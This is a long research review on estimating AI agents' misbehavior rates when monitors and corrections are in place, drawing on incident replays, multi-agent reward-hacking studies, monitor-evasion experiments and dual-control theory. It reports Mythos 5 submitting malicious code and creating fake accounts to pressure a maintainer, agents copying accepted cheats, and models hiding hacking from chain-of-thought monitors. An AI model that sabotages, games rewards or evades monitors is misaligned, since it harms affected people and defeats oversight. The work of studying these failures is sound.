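The model and tasks stayed the same, so the added sentence probably caused each fall in cheating. It is much harder to tell which part of the sentence's meaning caused it. A notice about a reviewer who checks for cheating implies both that someone is watching and that cheating is unwanted. The last of the added sentences doesn't mention watching and had the largest effect, so a fall after a monitoring notice doesn't prove that the model fears getting caught. However, the sentence about recording contains no rule and still removed most of the cheating.

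Ghosh also offered the model a command line falsely described as unrecorded. The model didn't use it for any of the four remaining cheats. This is evidence against the idea that the model calculates its chances of detection, but four cases are too few to rule out that it would use that command line for half of such cheats.

These experiments changed only the model's input text and did not block any of its actions, so they do not measure the effect of an actual refusal. Leaving out the notice also does not guarantee that the model behaves as it would unwatched, because it may act by default as if somebody will read the transcript.

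The AI Security Institute's replay of its incident separated the effect of telling the model a fact from the effect of prohibiting an action. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements or pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model then continued in a simulation with no internet access. They ran the simulation 25 times at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16.

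The attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 prepared, attempted or completed an attack in all 25 runs, though by the 3/N rule the true rate could be as low as about 88%. The edits did change what the model said when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it directly about the maintainer in separate runs. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

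When a section forbidding attacks was added to the summary, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The effect is large, although the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 3% to 31%. In both this experiment and Ghosh's, a plain rule had more effect than information about the situation. A correction that only informs the agent may be much weaker than one that forbids something.

The replay began after the model had planned its attack, so the results apply to that history. In 100 new simulated scenarios, which also began with a summary of failed attempts, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. A model's beliefs about the setting can bias such figures, because it may attack more if it thinks its target is simulated and less if it suspects a test of its alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models raised it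 more often and attacked less, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to better alignment.

### When agents see one another's work

OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorized GitHub post, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, another company's model. The post contained a useful training method and caused no harm, but correcting one agent had not undone its influence on another. Statisticians call this interference, where the treatment of one case affects the outcome of another.

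*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 preregistered experiments, with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, to study how cheating spreads. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test and were told not to cheat to pass it. Most experiments used the same OpenAI model, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code that labeled each entry accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

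Those two groups formed on their own as the teams worked, so they may have differed in other ways, but experiments in which Vaid controlled the record confirm the effect. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the same model, and from 9% to 86% in an older one. The 44% rate was so high because the instructions in that experiment said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

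Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. Judged by its own log, this reviewer would look nearly perfect, even though the cheats it caught went on to influence other agents. Vaid suggests that agents treat the acceptance label as permission and learn a working method from the code itself. A rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method. It is not yet known whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop the copying.

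The effect of a correction also depended on what came before it. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record was unlabeled, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid chose where to place the first cheater, but the way cheating spread determined which other agents had cheating neighbors, so the gap between 44% and 2% is not a randomized estimate.

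For this model, starting a new session removed most of the influence, which is encouraging for anyone who counts first attempts. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Agents with a richer memory than a page of notes might carry more over.

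Interference can badly mislead a company that withholds correction from a few agents to find the uncorrected rate. Suppose agents work in large teams with a shared record, and blocking a cheat also keeps it out of the record. If the company leaves one agent in 100 uncorrected, almost all of that agent's teammates are still corrected, so it seldom sees a cheat. If Vaid's network figures applied here, the company might measure a rate near 2%, although ending correction for everyone could push the rate toward 44%. The uncorrected agents' cheats would also reach their corrected teammates, making the two groups look more alike than they should. Randomly choosing whole teams to leave uncorrected would avoid both problems, provided the teams don't share records.

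### What "uncorrected" can mean

The definition of the uncorrected rate holds the model and the traffic fixed. Because of carryover, the definition also has to specify the agent's history, what the agent expects, and what other agents are doing.

Suppose the model in the running example tries to misbehave in 1% of sessions when it expects people to act on the monitor's findings, and in 3% when it expects nobody to. If the company quietly stops acting on flags in a random set of sessions, it will measure 1%. If it tells the model about the change, it will measure 3%. Both are uncorrected rates, but only the second shows how often the model tries to misbehave when it expects no correction.

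| What goes uncorrected | What stays as it was | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| One action, after the usual history | Everything up to that action | Whether a particular block was worthwhile |
| One session, without the model knowing | The model's expectations and the other agents | Whether to relax correction in a few sessions |
| All sessions, with the model able to find out | The model's weights and the traffic | Whether to remove a safeguard for good |

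A company deciding whether to remove a safeguard permanently should be wary of relying on a small, secret trial, because its AI agents may find out about the trial from their instructions, from shared records, or by noticing that nothing stops them any more.

Some comparisons are still valid. If sessions are randomly assigned to run with or without correction, and don't affect one another, comparing the share that end in harm is valid even when agents retry. The result includes everything the refusals led to, which is also what users experience. Comparing the two groups partway through, say among agents still running after an hour, is not valid, because correction affects which agents are still running. Rerunning a session from one recorded point, with and without a particular correction, gives a valid comparison for that point and its history, as long as the simulation is realistic.

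Two gates can be compared by the model's first attempts under each, provided that every session starts fresh and the model expects the same oversight under both. Total attempts don't allow a fair comparison because one gate may lead to more retries. Comparing behavior before and after an incident is the least reliable method, because companies usually respond to an incident by changing the model, the instructions and the monitor together, as OpenAI did.

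Claims about what a model can do are more reliable than claims about how often it does it. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that if a model does something in a test, that proves it can do it under those conditions, whatever it believed at the time. Mythos 5 continued the attack 25 times out of 25, which is strong evidence that it can do so but does not imply that it would attack in every session, or even in most.

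## What does a monitor still measure once its findings are used to retrain or patch the system?

A monitor's error rates describe how it performs on one model's behavior. When a company retrains the model on what the monitor finds, the behavior changes, and the error rates can change too. Suppose the company in the running example retrains its model to avoid whatever the monitor flags, and the monitor then catches 200 attempts in the next 100,000 sessions instead of 800. Either of the last two rows would explain the drop.

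| | Attempts | Share caught | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| After, if the model behaves better | 250 | 80% | 200 | 50 |
| After, if the monitor misses more | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 800 |

The monitor's log looks the same in both rows, but missed attempts have fallen by three-quarters in one and quadrupled in the other. A random audit of 5,000 unflagged sessions would distinguish the two cases, because reviewers should find about three attempts if the model behaves better and about 41 if the monitor misses more.

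A monitor can get worse even if the model isn't trying to deceive it. Suppose a monitor catches 800 of 1,000 attempts at misbehavior, all of them file deletions, and misses the other 200, all of them overstated results. Training that penalizes flagged sessions can eliminate the deletions but not the overstatements, which it never penalizes. The model then misbehaves much less, but the monitor catches none of the misbehavior that remains. A company that still assumes 80% sensitivity will take the absence of flags to mean that the misbehavior has stopped.

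### Penalizing what the monitor flags

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what earned more reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. An obvious countermeasure is to have a monitor score each attempt for signs of hacking and subtract that score from the reward.

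In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI first clearly demonstrated how this can fail. Their monitor read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and training penalized reasoning that showed a plan to hack. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) points out that Baker's team used the true record of which attempts were hacks only for evaluation, so they could track hacking separately from the monitor's score. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, and the visible evidence of hacking disappeared faster than the hacking did.

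A more recent experiment shows that a low score can mean little. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on short programming problems. Each problem had one test visible to the model and two hidden tests. The reward depended on the visible test, so a program could earn it just by containing the expected answer. They counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test.

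They trained the model against three monitors. One was a probe that read the model's internal activations. The other two estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because this kind of hack is available from the start. One of these two checked five points in the reasoning, and the other checked one.

All three monitors had first passed an offline test on 256 recorded attempts, half of them hacks. The probe had an AUROC of 0.78 for telling hacks from honest solutions, the five-point monitor 0.75 and the single-point one 0.73. A fourth monitor, a language model that judged the text, scored 0.51, about as good as guessing, and Zhou and Tao left it out of the training runs. They trained with each remaining monitor three times, changing only the random seed, and examined 128 attempts at the end of each run.

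| Monitor used in training | Median monitor score at the end | Hacking share in each run |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 98% |
| Probe | practically 0 | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Early answer, five points | 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Early answer, one point | 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% |

All six runs with an early-answer monitor ended with a median score of zero, but their hacking shares ranged from 9% to 94%. The average score was no better a guide to hacking, since the single-point run that hacked most had the lowest average of the single-point runs.

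The probe failed because, during training, the software read it at a different place in the text from where it had passed the offline test. Its score there was near zero from the first recorded step, whatever the model did, which would have reassured anyone watching even though these three runs effectively had no monitor.

Three runs per monitor are enough to show that both outcomes can occur, but too few to estimate how often or to rank the monitors. Even if all three runs with one monitor had one outcome and all three with another had the other, the p-value would be 0.1. All the runs used one environment and one small model. Zhou and Tao also chose very weak regularization, the part of training that holds a model close to its starting point, and earlier work had found hacking and evasion common in such settings. Their penalty compared each attempt only with other attempts at the same problem,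 which made a score of zero easy to reach. Even the better runs still hacked 9% to 16% of the time after 120 training steps, and the effect of further training is unknown.

### Monitors can fail without being trained against

A monitor may fail even if its score is left out of the reward. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models, without a monitor, on rewards that contradicted the task. They rewarded models for exceeding a word limit, for preferring Gemini's answers to Claude's although people had liked both equally, or for writing code that passed some of its tests but not all.

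The models ended up hacking in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on a correct reward. A monitor that read the task and the chain of thought flagged only 18% of the hacks. The models' reasoning was mostly about the task as instructed, or shrank to a few uninformative words, while their output did what the reward favored. A more capable monitor helped only where the reasoning contained signs of hacking.

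A company that still assumed a sensitivity of 80% would estimate from these catches that the hacking rate was about 20% instead of 87%.

Yan and Hewitt raised the share of hacks caught to 85%. They had a language model compare training attempts with their rewards and describe what the reward seemed to favor. They then retrained each model from the start, including this description in half of its attempts, so that the model learned to state the real objective in its reasoning. Hacking fell only from 87% to 79%, so the method mainly improves the monitor's evidence. It also caused more false alarms on correctly trained models, especially in the task about comparing answers.

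Chains of thought can also enter the reward by accident. OpenAI discovered that some of its graders in reinforcement learning had been able to read the models' reasoning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, its account of the problem, reports no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from the reasoning) but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic made the same mistake in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models.

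Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and judges that the analysis removes about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the affected models. But the review also describes damage that OpenAI's measurements could miss. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalizes only those attempts. Training would remove the mentions but barely change the overall monitorability score. Redwood Research puts the chance that training suppressed this kind of evidence at perhaps 3%. That is low, but estimating the rate of a rare and serious misbehavior depends on such mentions.

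### When a penalty does reduce the behavior

Training against a monitor can also work as intended. Cundy and Gleave trained models to answer questions about information in their instructions, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted that information. In their scheme a truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the detector caught was worth −1, and a lie that it missed was worth 2. If the detector caught a share s of lies purely at random, the average lie would earn

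2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s

and lying would stop paying as soon as s passed one-third. In the experiment, a detector needed to be far better than that. Models that learned from their own attempts lied more than 85% of the time when the detector's sensitivity was below about 70%. A likely reason is that a detector doesn't miss lies at random, so a model that tries many answers can discover which lies get through and tell more of those.

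Above that level the results were much better. One model trained with a 95% sensitive detector lied in only 8% of its answers. With a detector of about 70% sensitivity, lying fell toward zero as Cundy and Gleave strengthened the regularization. Their usual setting was nominally a thousand times stronger than Zhou and Tao's, which may explain part of the difference between the studies, though the tasks differ too. Models that learned from a fixed set of example answers, and so had little chance to explore, lied less than 25% of the time with detectors of realistic sensitivity.

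In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested the idea about random errors. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on coding problems with a loophole, and repeated every experiment with ten seeds. With ordinary probes and language-model judges as monitors, most runs still ended in hacking. The researchers then built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. At 90% or even 70% accuracy, these matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because their errors had no pattern for the model to learn.

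Penalties also work better when honest work earns more reward. For the 90% accurate monitor, Wong and colleagues calculate an average reward of 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, which succeeded about 35% of the time. Honest attempts earn more on easier problems. Even with no monitor, only 60% of runs on the easiest set of problems ended in hacking, compared with all runs on the hardest set.

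Wong and colleagues applied these lessons in two other environments. They lowered the monitor's threshold so that it caught more hacks and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge, and for probes they discarded flagged attempts instead of penalizing them. In a medical chat task, where a model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, hacking fell by 22 to 23 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task that rewarded invented facts, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

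Weak or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking, while penalties that dominated the reward encouraged the model to optimize for the monitor's score instead of the task. At the most extreme setting for probes, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only incorrect answers. These were small models with known loopholes, so the thresholds probably won't apply to large models, whose loopholes nobody has listed.

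### A check that stays out of training

All of these researchers could tell success from failure because they had labels that were never used in training. A company needs something similar, ideally a behavioral check, which looks at what the model did rather than how suspicious it seemed. For code, that can mean hidden tests, and for an agent, it can mean comparing the files and permissions it was supposed to change with the ones it changed. These checks also have gaps, since, as Zhou and Tao note, a program can pass a couple of hidden tests without being a general solution.

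When there is no behavioral check, the usual substitute is a second monitor, but it may weaken along with the first. In three of the runs by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34%. The estimates are rough, with one interval running from 12% to 48%, but the judges clearly shared weaknesses. Estimating the total number of attempts from the overlap between two monitors would then give too low a number.

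Even a check kept out of the reward gives biased results if the company uses it to choose which model to release. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, all of which misbehave in 1% of sessions, and runs each through the same 1,000 test sessions. It will count ten misbehaviors per version on average, but chance alone will make the lowest of the ten counts about 5.5. If the company releases that version and reports its test result, the reported rate will be about 0.55%, when the true rate is 1%. A new set of 1,000 sessions, run only after the choice, would again show about ten misbehaviors.

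Repeated use has the same effect more slowly. Each time developers look at the result and change something in response, a little information about those test sessions gets into the model, its prompt or its monitor. After enough rounds, the system is better fitted to the test than to real traffic. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes this in machine learning, where comparing scores on a reused test set with scores on one used only once often reveals substantial overfitting. Tests built from past incidents are especially prone to this problem because developers train on the failures in them.

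*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a method for reusing a test set more safely. It draws on differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much an answer reveals about any single record. A simple way for a company to apply the principle is to tell developers whether a version passed but not which sessions it failed, and to limit how often they can ask. The company can also regularly replace the test sessions with new ones from current traffic.

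Old tests are still useful, and *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. It also proposes measuring drift, the share of requests for which two successive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or asking a person. Suppose the old version misbehaves by choosing the wrong outcome on ten of 1,000 requests, and the new one does so on ten different requests. The misbehavior rate is 1% for both, but the drift is at least 2%, and the company can read the requests whose outcomes changed. Drift doesn't measure changes in the content of an answer if the type of outcome stays the same.

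### Patches and the worst week

A prompt patch can weaken a monitor in much the same way as retraining, even though it doesn't train the model. If a team tries five wordings and keeps the one that produces the fewest flags, it may have selected the wording that best reduces misbehavior or the one that best hides it from the monitor. The team should therefore audit unflagged sessions after a patch, as it would after retraining.

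Patches can look more effective than they are even if the monitor makes no mistakes, because people tend to patch whatever looked worst last week. Suppose a company sorts its flags into 20 categories, each with a constant expected count of 10 a week, and the counts vary only by chance. The highest of the 20 counts will average about 16. That category's expected count the following week is 10, almost 40% lower, even without a fix. A useless patch will therefore seem to work almost every time. A patch that halves the problem will also look better than it is, because the count will fall from about 16 to about 5.

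Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that it is easily mistaken for a program's effect when there is no equivalent comparison group, because health programs often enroll people when their costs or symptoms are at their highest. The paper suggests measuring regression to the mean in periods without intervention or in a control group.

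The company's simplest defense is to compare the count after the patch with the category's average over several earlier months, not with the week that prompted the patch. It could also leave the second-highest category unpatched for a week. That category's count, about 15 on average, should also fall to about 10. If the two categories fall by similar proportions, there is no reason to credit the patch. The delay is acceptable for a minor nuisance such as badly formatted reports, but not for leaked passwords.

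### Which version produced the record?

A before-and-after comparison also assumes that nothing else changed, but a company that rents its model from another company may have no way to know whether that is true. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a deployed system's behavior without public disclosure. Without changing the model itself, a provider can alter the system prompt, a safety classifier or the rules that route requests to different models, and customers will still see the same model name.

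*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 audit, examined the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. It found that none of the 13 enabled an outsider to link a published safety evaluation to the system now in service. Making that link would require a version name for the evaluated model, a matching name in the provider's responses, and a clear account of which changes trigger a new evaluation. The audit also ran four small tests of deployed systems and found that behavior could vary with the host, the language and the date, but outsiders could not determine why without version records.

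In a separate review, Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine model providers they examined offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a full list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. A customer whose records contain only that name can't tell which sessions came from which model.

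Missing version records can also make it impossible to judge a fix. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of the regulatory proceedings in late 2025 over xAI's model Grok. Investigators could not reliably distinguish the version that had produced harmful outputs from the version deployed as the remedy, so they had no sound baseline for comparison.

A customer can partly protect itself by requesting a dated model version and recording it for every session, along with the versions of its own prompt and monitor. It can also keep running a fixed set of test requests with the old prompt after it introduces a patch. If the results under the old prompt change by more than they normally do between repeated runs, something on the provider's side has probably changed too, and the patch is not the only cause of any improvement or decline.

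A monitor's measurements stay current between updates only if the model stays fixed during that time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models that would keep learning from their users after release. Any measurement of such a model would go out of date as it learned, and frequent testing would not fully solve the problem, because the model would also learn from the tests.

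## When is it worth relaxing correction in order to learn?

To measure a model's uncorrected rate directly, a company has to leave some sessions uncorrected, and some of those may end in harm. Whether the measurement justifies that risk depends mostly on how bad the harm would be and how many later sessions will benefit. Control engineers have a theory of this choice, because they learn little about a plant while it runs smoothly and have to disturb it to learn more.

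### Steering and learning with one action

Feldbaum (1960), in *Dual control theory. I*, introduced dual control, which means choosing actions both to steer a system well now and to learn about it for later. Feldbaum (1964), in *On a class of dual control learning systems*, described it as combining "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with actions that bring the system to the required state. Engineers call these trial actions probing.

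The plant has unknown parameters, and the controller works from a belief b, which gives a probability to each possible set of values. Every action has a cost and may produce data, and Bayes' rule turns the data and the old belief into a new belief, b′. The cost-to-go V(b) is the lowest expected total of all the costs still to come:

V(b) = min over actions of E[cost + V(b′)]

The first term is the immediate loss from an action. The second includes the benefit of learning, because a more accurate belief usually leads to later actions with smaller losses. *Dual control theory. II* (1960) derives the optimal rule in general form.

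Simpler controllers leave out the value of learning. Take a plant in which a share c of the output carries over to the next step and each unit of input adds h, so that y(t+1) = c·y(t) + h·u(t) + noise, and suppose the aim is to keep y near zero. A certainty-equivalent controller treats its estimates of c and h as if they were exact:

u = −(c/h)·y

A cautious controller minimizes the expected squared output one step ahead, allowing for the uncertainty in h. If p is the variance of that estimate, and its error is unrelated to the error in c, then

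u = −c·h/(h² + p)·y

Åström (1975) gives more general versions of both formulas in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*. With c estimated at 0.9 and h at 1, the certainty-equivalent input is −0.9y. The cautious input is −0.45y if p is 1 and −0.09y if p is 9. A probing controller would instead move the input more than the next step requires, to learn h. In *Caution and probing in stochastic control*, Jacobs and Patchell (1972) conclude that a good control law may need terms for both caution and probing.

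Engineers can rarely compute the optimal mixture, because V has to assign a cost to every possible belief, and each belief is a probability distribution. With three unknown parameters and ten possible values for each, a belief consists of 1,000 probabilities. If each probability is rounded to a multiple of one tenth, there are still about 3 × 10²³ possible beliefs. *Analysis of Approximations to Dual Control* (Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark, 1999) traces the difficulty to the need to alternate between minimizing and averaging, once for each step into the future. Åström reports that the intense interest of the 1960s ended in despair for this reason. Engineers have since developed many approximate dual controllers, and *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Wittenmark, 1995) surveys them.

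### The turn-off phenomenon

Under the cautious formula, the input shrinks to a tenth of its former size when p rises from 0 to 9. The information about h grows with the square of the input, so the controller then learns about h a hundred times more slowly. If h also drifts, the uncertainty may grow further, which shrinks the input again. The controller has in effect removed its own persistent excitation. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, the subject of Wittenmark's 1971 report *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a set of lecture slides, recommends cautious controllers only for plants whose parameters are constant or nearly so.

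A cautious overseer of an AI agent blocks more actions, and so doesn't see what those actions would have done. A cautious engineer can have the same problem, because a tiny input doesn't show what a larger one would have done.

### A 300-session probe

Suppose a company's agent has a tool for changing access permissions. The company believes that leaving the tool available would cause harm in either 0.1% or 2% of sessions, with equal odds, and each harm costs $100. Blocking the tool altogether prevents the harm but costs $1 per session in lost work, and it leaves no trace of what the agent would have done. The expected harm in an unblocked session is

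½ × 0.1% × $100 + ½ × 2% × $100 = $0.05 + $1.00 = $1.05

An overseer who thinks only about the next session will therefore block. With n sessions left, the full problem is

Vₙ(b) = min{ $1 + Vₙ₋₁(b), expected harm + E[Vₙ₋₁(b′)] }

Blocking the tool doesn't change the belief b, so the short-sighted overseer faces the same choice in the next session and blocks the tool again. Over 10,000 sessions, blocking costs $10,000. If the true rate is 0.1%, leaving the tool available would have cost about $1,000.

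The company could instead leave the tool available for 300 sessions. The expected harm is $315, compared with $300 for blocking, so the probe costs $15 more. Suppose the company then blocks the tool again if it sees three or more harms, and otherwise leaves it available for the remaining 9,700 sessions.

| True harm rate | Chance of two harms or fewer | Saving if the company then stops blocking | Contribution to expected gain |
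|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | $0.90 × 9,700 = $8,730 | ½ × 99.6% × $8,730 = $4,349 |
| 2% | 6.0% | −$1.00 × 9,700 = −$9,700 | −½ × 6.0% × $9,700 = −$292 |

The expected gain is $4,042 after subtracting the $15. Learning the true rate for free would save the company $4,500, so the probe provides about 90% of the possible gain.

A cutoff of two harms is slightly better than three. After exactly two harms, there is a 57% chance that the rate is 2%, and the expected harm per session is $1.18, so blocking is cheaper. The next table uses the best cutoff for each probe length.

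| Sessions in the probe | Go back to blocking after | Extra cost of the probe | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 harm | $2.50 | $2,445 |
| 100 | 1 harm | $5 | $3,369 |
| 300 | 2 harms | $15 | $4,109 |
| 500 | 4 harms | $25 | $4,196 |
| 1,000 | 7 harms | $50 | $3,999 |

The 500-session probe gains slightly more than the 300-session one, but the company should expect about five harms from it instead of three. The company has no reason to delay a probe, since it learns nothing from blocked sessions and an earlier answer benefits more sessions. If the company replaces the model after 1,000 sessions, the 300-session probe gains only about $283.

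These figures assume that the company notices every harm. If it notices only half, the chance that it wrongly stops blocking when the true rate is 2% rises from under 2% to about 20%.

Bad luck can also lead the overseer to block the tool permanently. If the company starts out slightly more optimistic, with a 45% belief in the higher rate, the expected harm is just under $1, so even a short-sighted overseer leaves the tool available and starts to learn. But because a harm is 20 times as likely under the higher rate, a single one in the first 150 sessions is enough to make the overseer block the tool for good. This happens 14% of the time when the model is the safer one.

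### When harm is worse, or the log is enough

Probing quickly becomes less worthwhile as harm gets more expensive. At $500 per harm, the 300 sessions cost $1,275 more than blocking, and the best policy is to stop blocking only if none of them ends in harm. The expected gain is then about $420. Above roughly $560 per harm, this probe loses money. Above $1,000, no result could justify relaxing correction, because even at the lower rate the tool would do more than $1 of harm per session.

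This calculation should not treat irreversible harm as just a large dollar loss. The $15 is worth paying because savings in later sessions make up for it, but no number of $1 savings will restore the only copy of someone's research data. A company can reasonably exclude such harms from a probe, for example by leaving the tool available only on systems it can restore from a backup.

The calculation also changes if the log records what the agent tried to do. Instead of removing the tool, the company could let the agent request permission changes and refuse each one. A reviewer can often tell from the request whether the change would have done harm. The company then learns as much by blocking as by not blocking, so it can block for 300 sessions, read the requests, and decide without allowing any harm. Jacobs and Patchell call this property neutrality. In a neutral problem, the choice of action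 doesn't affect how fast uncertainty shrinks, so probing has no benefit.

The reviewers don't have to be very accurate. If a quarter of the requests they count as harmful would have failed anyway, their count is a third too high, which hardly matters when one possible rate is 20 times the other. A blocked email is much harder to judge, because the harm depends on what the recipient would have done.

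### Good decisions and biased estimates

Once a second harm occurs in a 300-session probe, the company knows it will go back to blocking, so it may as well do so immediately. Stopping early doesn't change the final decision, but it cuts the expected number of harms from 3.15 to 1.14 and raises the expected gain from $4,109 to $4,207.

Ending a probe in response to harms also biases the obvious estimate of the harm rate, which is the number of harms divided by the number of sessions. If the true rate is 2%, this estimate will average almost 4%, because the probe usually ends right after a harm, when the observed rate has just jumped. If a probe always runs until its second harm, the company can remove the bias by using 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of sessions, but few real decision rules have such a simple fix.

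Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a general result of this kind for someone who repeatedly chooses which of several options to sample next, based on earlier results. Suppose that better results never make an option less likely to be chosen, and that the results of an option that isn't chosen don't affect the choice among the others. Then every option's sample mean is too low on average, unless the number of times it was sampled is unrelated to its results. This happens because an option with a lucky start gets more data, which pull its mean back toward the truth, while one with an unlucky start gets less, so its mean tends to stay low.

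In the smallest example, two treatments each get one trial, and the one that did better gets a third, with ties going to the first treatment. If both treatments succeed half the time, each one's observed success rate will average only 43.75%. For AI agents, where success means avoiding harm, underestimating the success rate means overestimating the harm rate. A company that gives more unsupervised work to the agents with the cleanest records will therefore tend to overestimate the harm rates of all its agents.

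*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that favoring good results when choosing what to sample makes the averages look worse than they should, but stopping as soon as the results look good makes them look better. Suppose the true harm rate is 1%, and a company stops its probe if the first 100 sessions are harmless but otherwise runs another 900. The rate it reports will average 0.67%. A real program may do both, so its records alone may not show whether its reported rate is too high or too low.

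Nie and colleagues tested three corrections. In one simulation, two options had true averages of 1 and 0.75, and a mostly greedy rule chose between them for 16 rounds. The ordinary averages came out 0.25 too low.

| Correction | What it requires | Mean squared error, compared with ordinary averages |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out half of the data from the choices | Twice as many samples, or half as many for each purpose | 123% |
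| Weight by inverse probability | Known chances of every choice | 244% |
| Model the choices explicitly | The exact decision rule, with added randomness | 52% |

Holding data out and inverse weighting both remove the bias, but they make a typical estimate less accurate. The explicit model did best here, though it requires the most knowledge of how people made the decisions. It also requires randomness added when the decisions were made, so it can't correct the bias in an old log recorded without it. When choices were purely greedy, some options were never tried again, so the bias did not go away with more data and was still about 0.2 after 1,000 rounds.

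Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, address the large errors of inverse weighting. Suppose a company leaves 10% of sessions uncorrected in January, grows more worried about what it sees, and leaves only 0.1% uncorrected in June. Each harm among the uncorrected sessions then counts as ten in January and as 1,000 in June. With equal traffic, the June estimate has about 100 times the variance, so most of the noise in a simple average of the two months comes from June. Hadad and colleagues start from an estimator that combines a prediction for each case with a weighted correction for the prediction's error. They then reweight the terms to control how much each contributes to the overall variance, which makes ordinary confidence intervals valid in large samples. The company would therefore give June less weight, which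 makes sense only if the model hasn't changed since January.

### Tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the same two aims as an overseer who wants both protection and knowledge. It audits suspicious returns to recover money, and it must also estimate the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg et al., 2022) explains that the IRS does these jobs separately. It audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year for the estimate, and chooses most other audits by risk. The risk-based audits aren't used to estimate misreported income.

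Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both find underpaid tax and estimate underpayment across all returns. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the true underpayment for every return, and let each method choose 600 returns a year. The greedy method picked the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. Their own method, adaptive bin sampling, sorts returns into groups with similar predicted risk. It then draws a group at random, with riskier groups more likely to be drawn, and picks a return at random within it. Since the chance of picking each return is known, weighting each audit result by the inverse of that chance gives an unbiased estimate.

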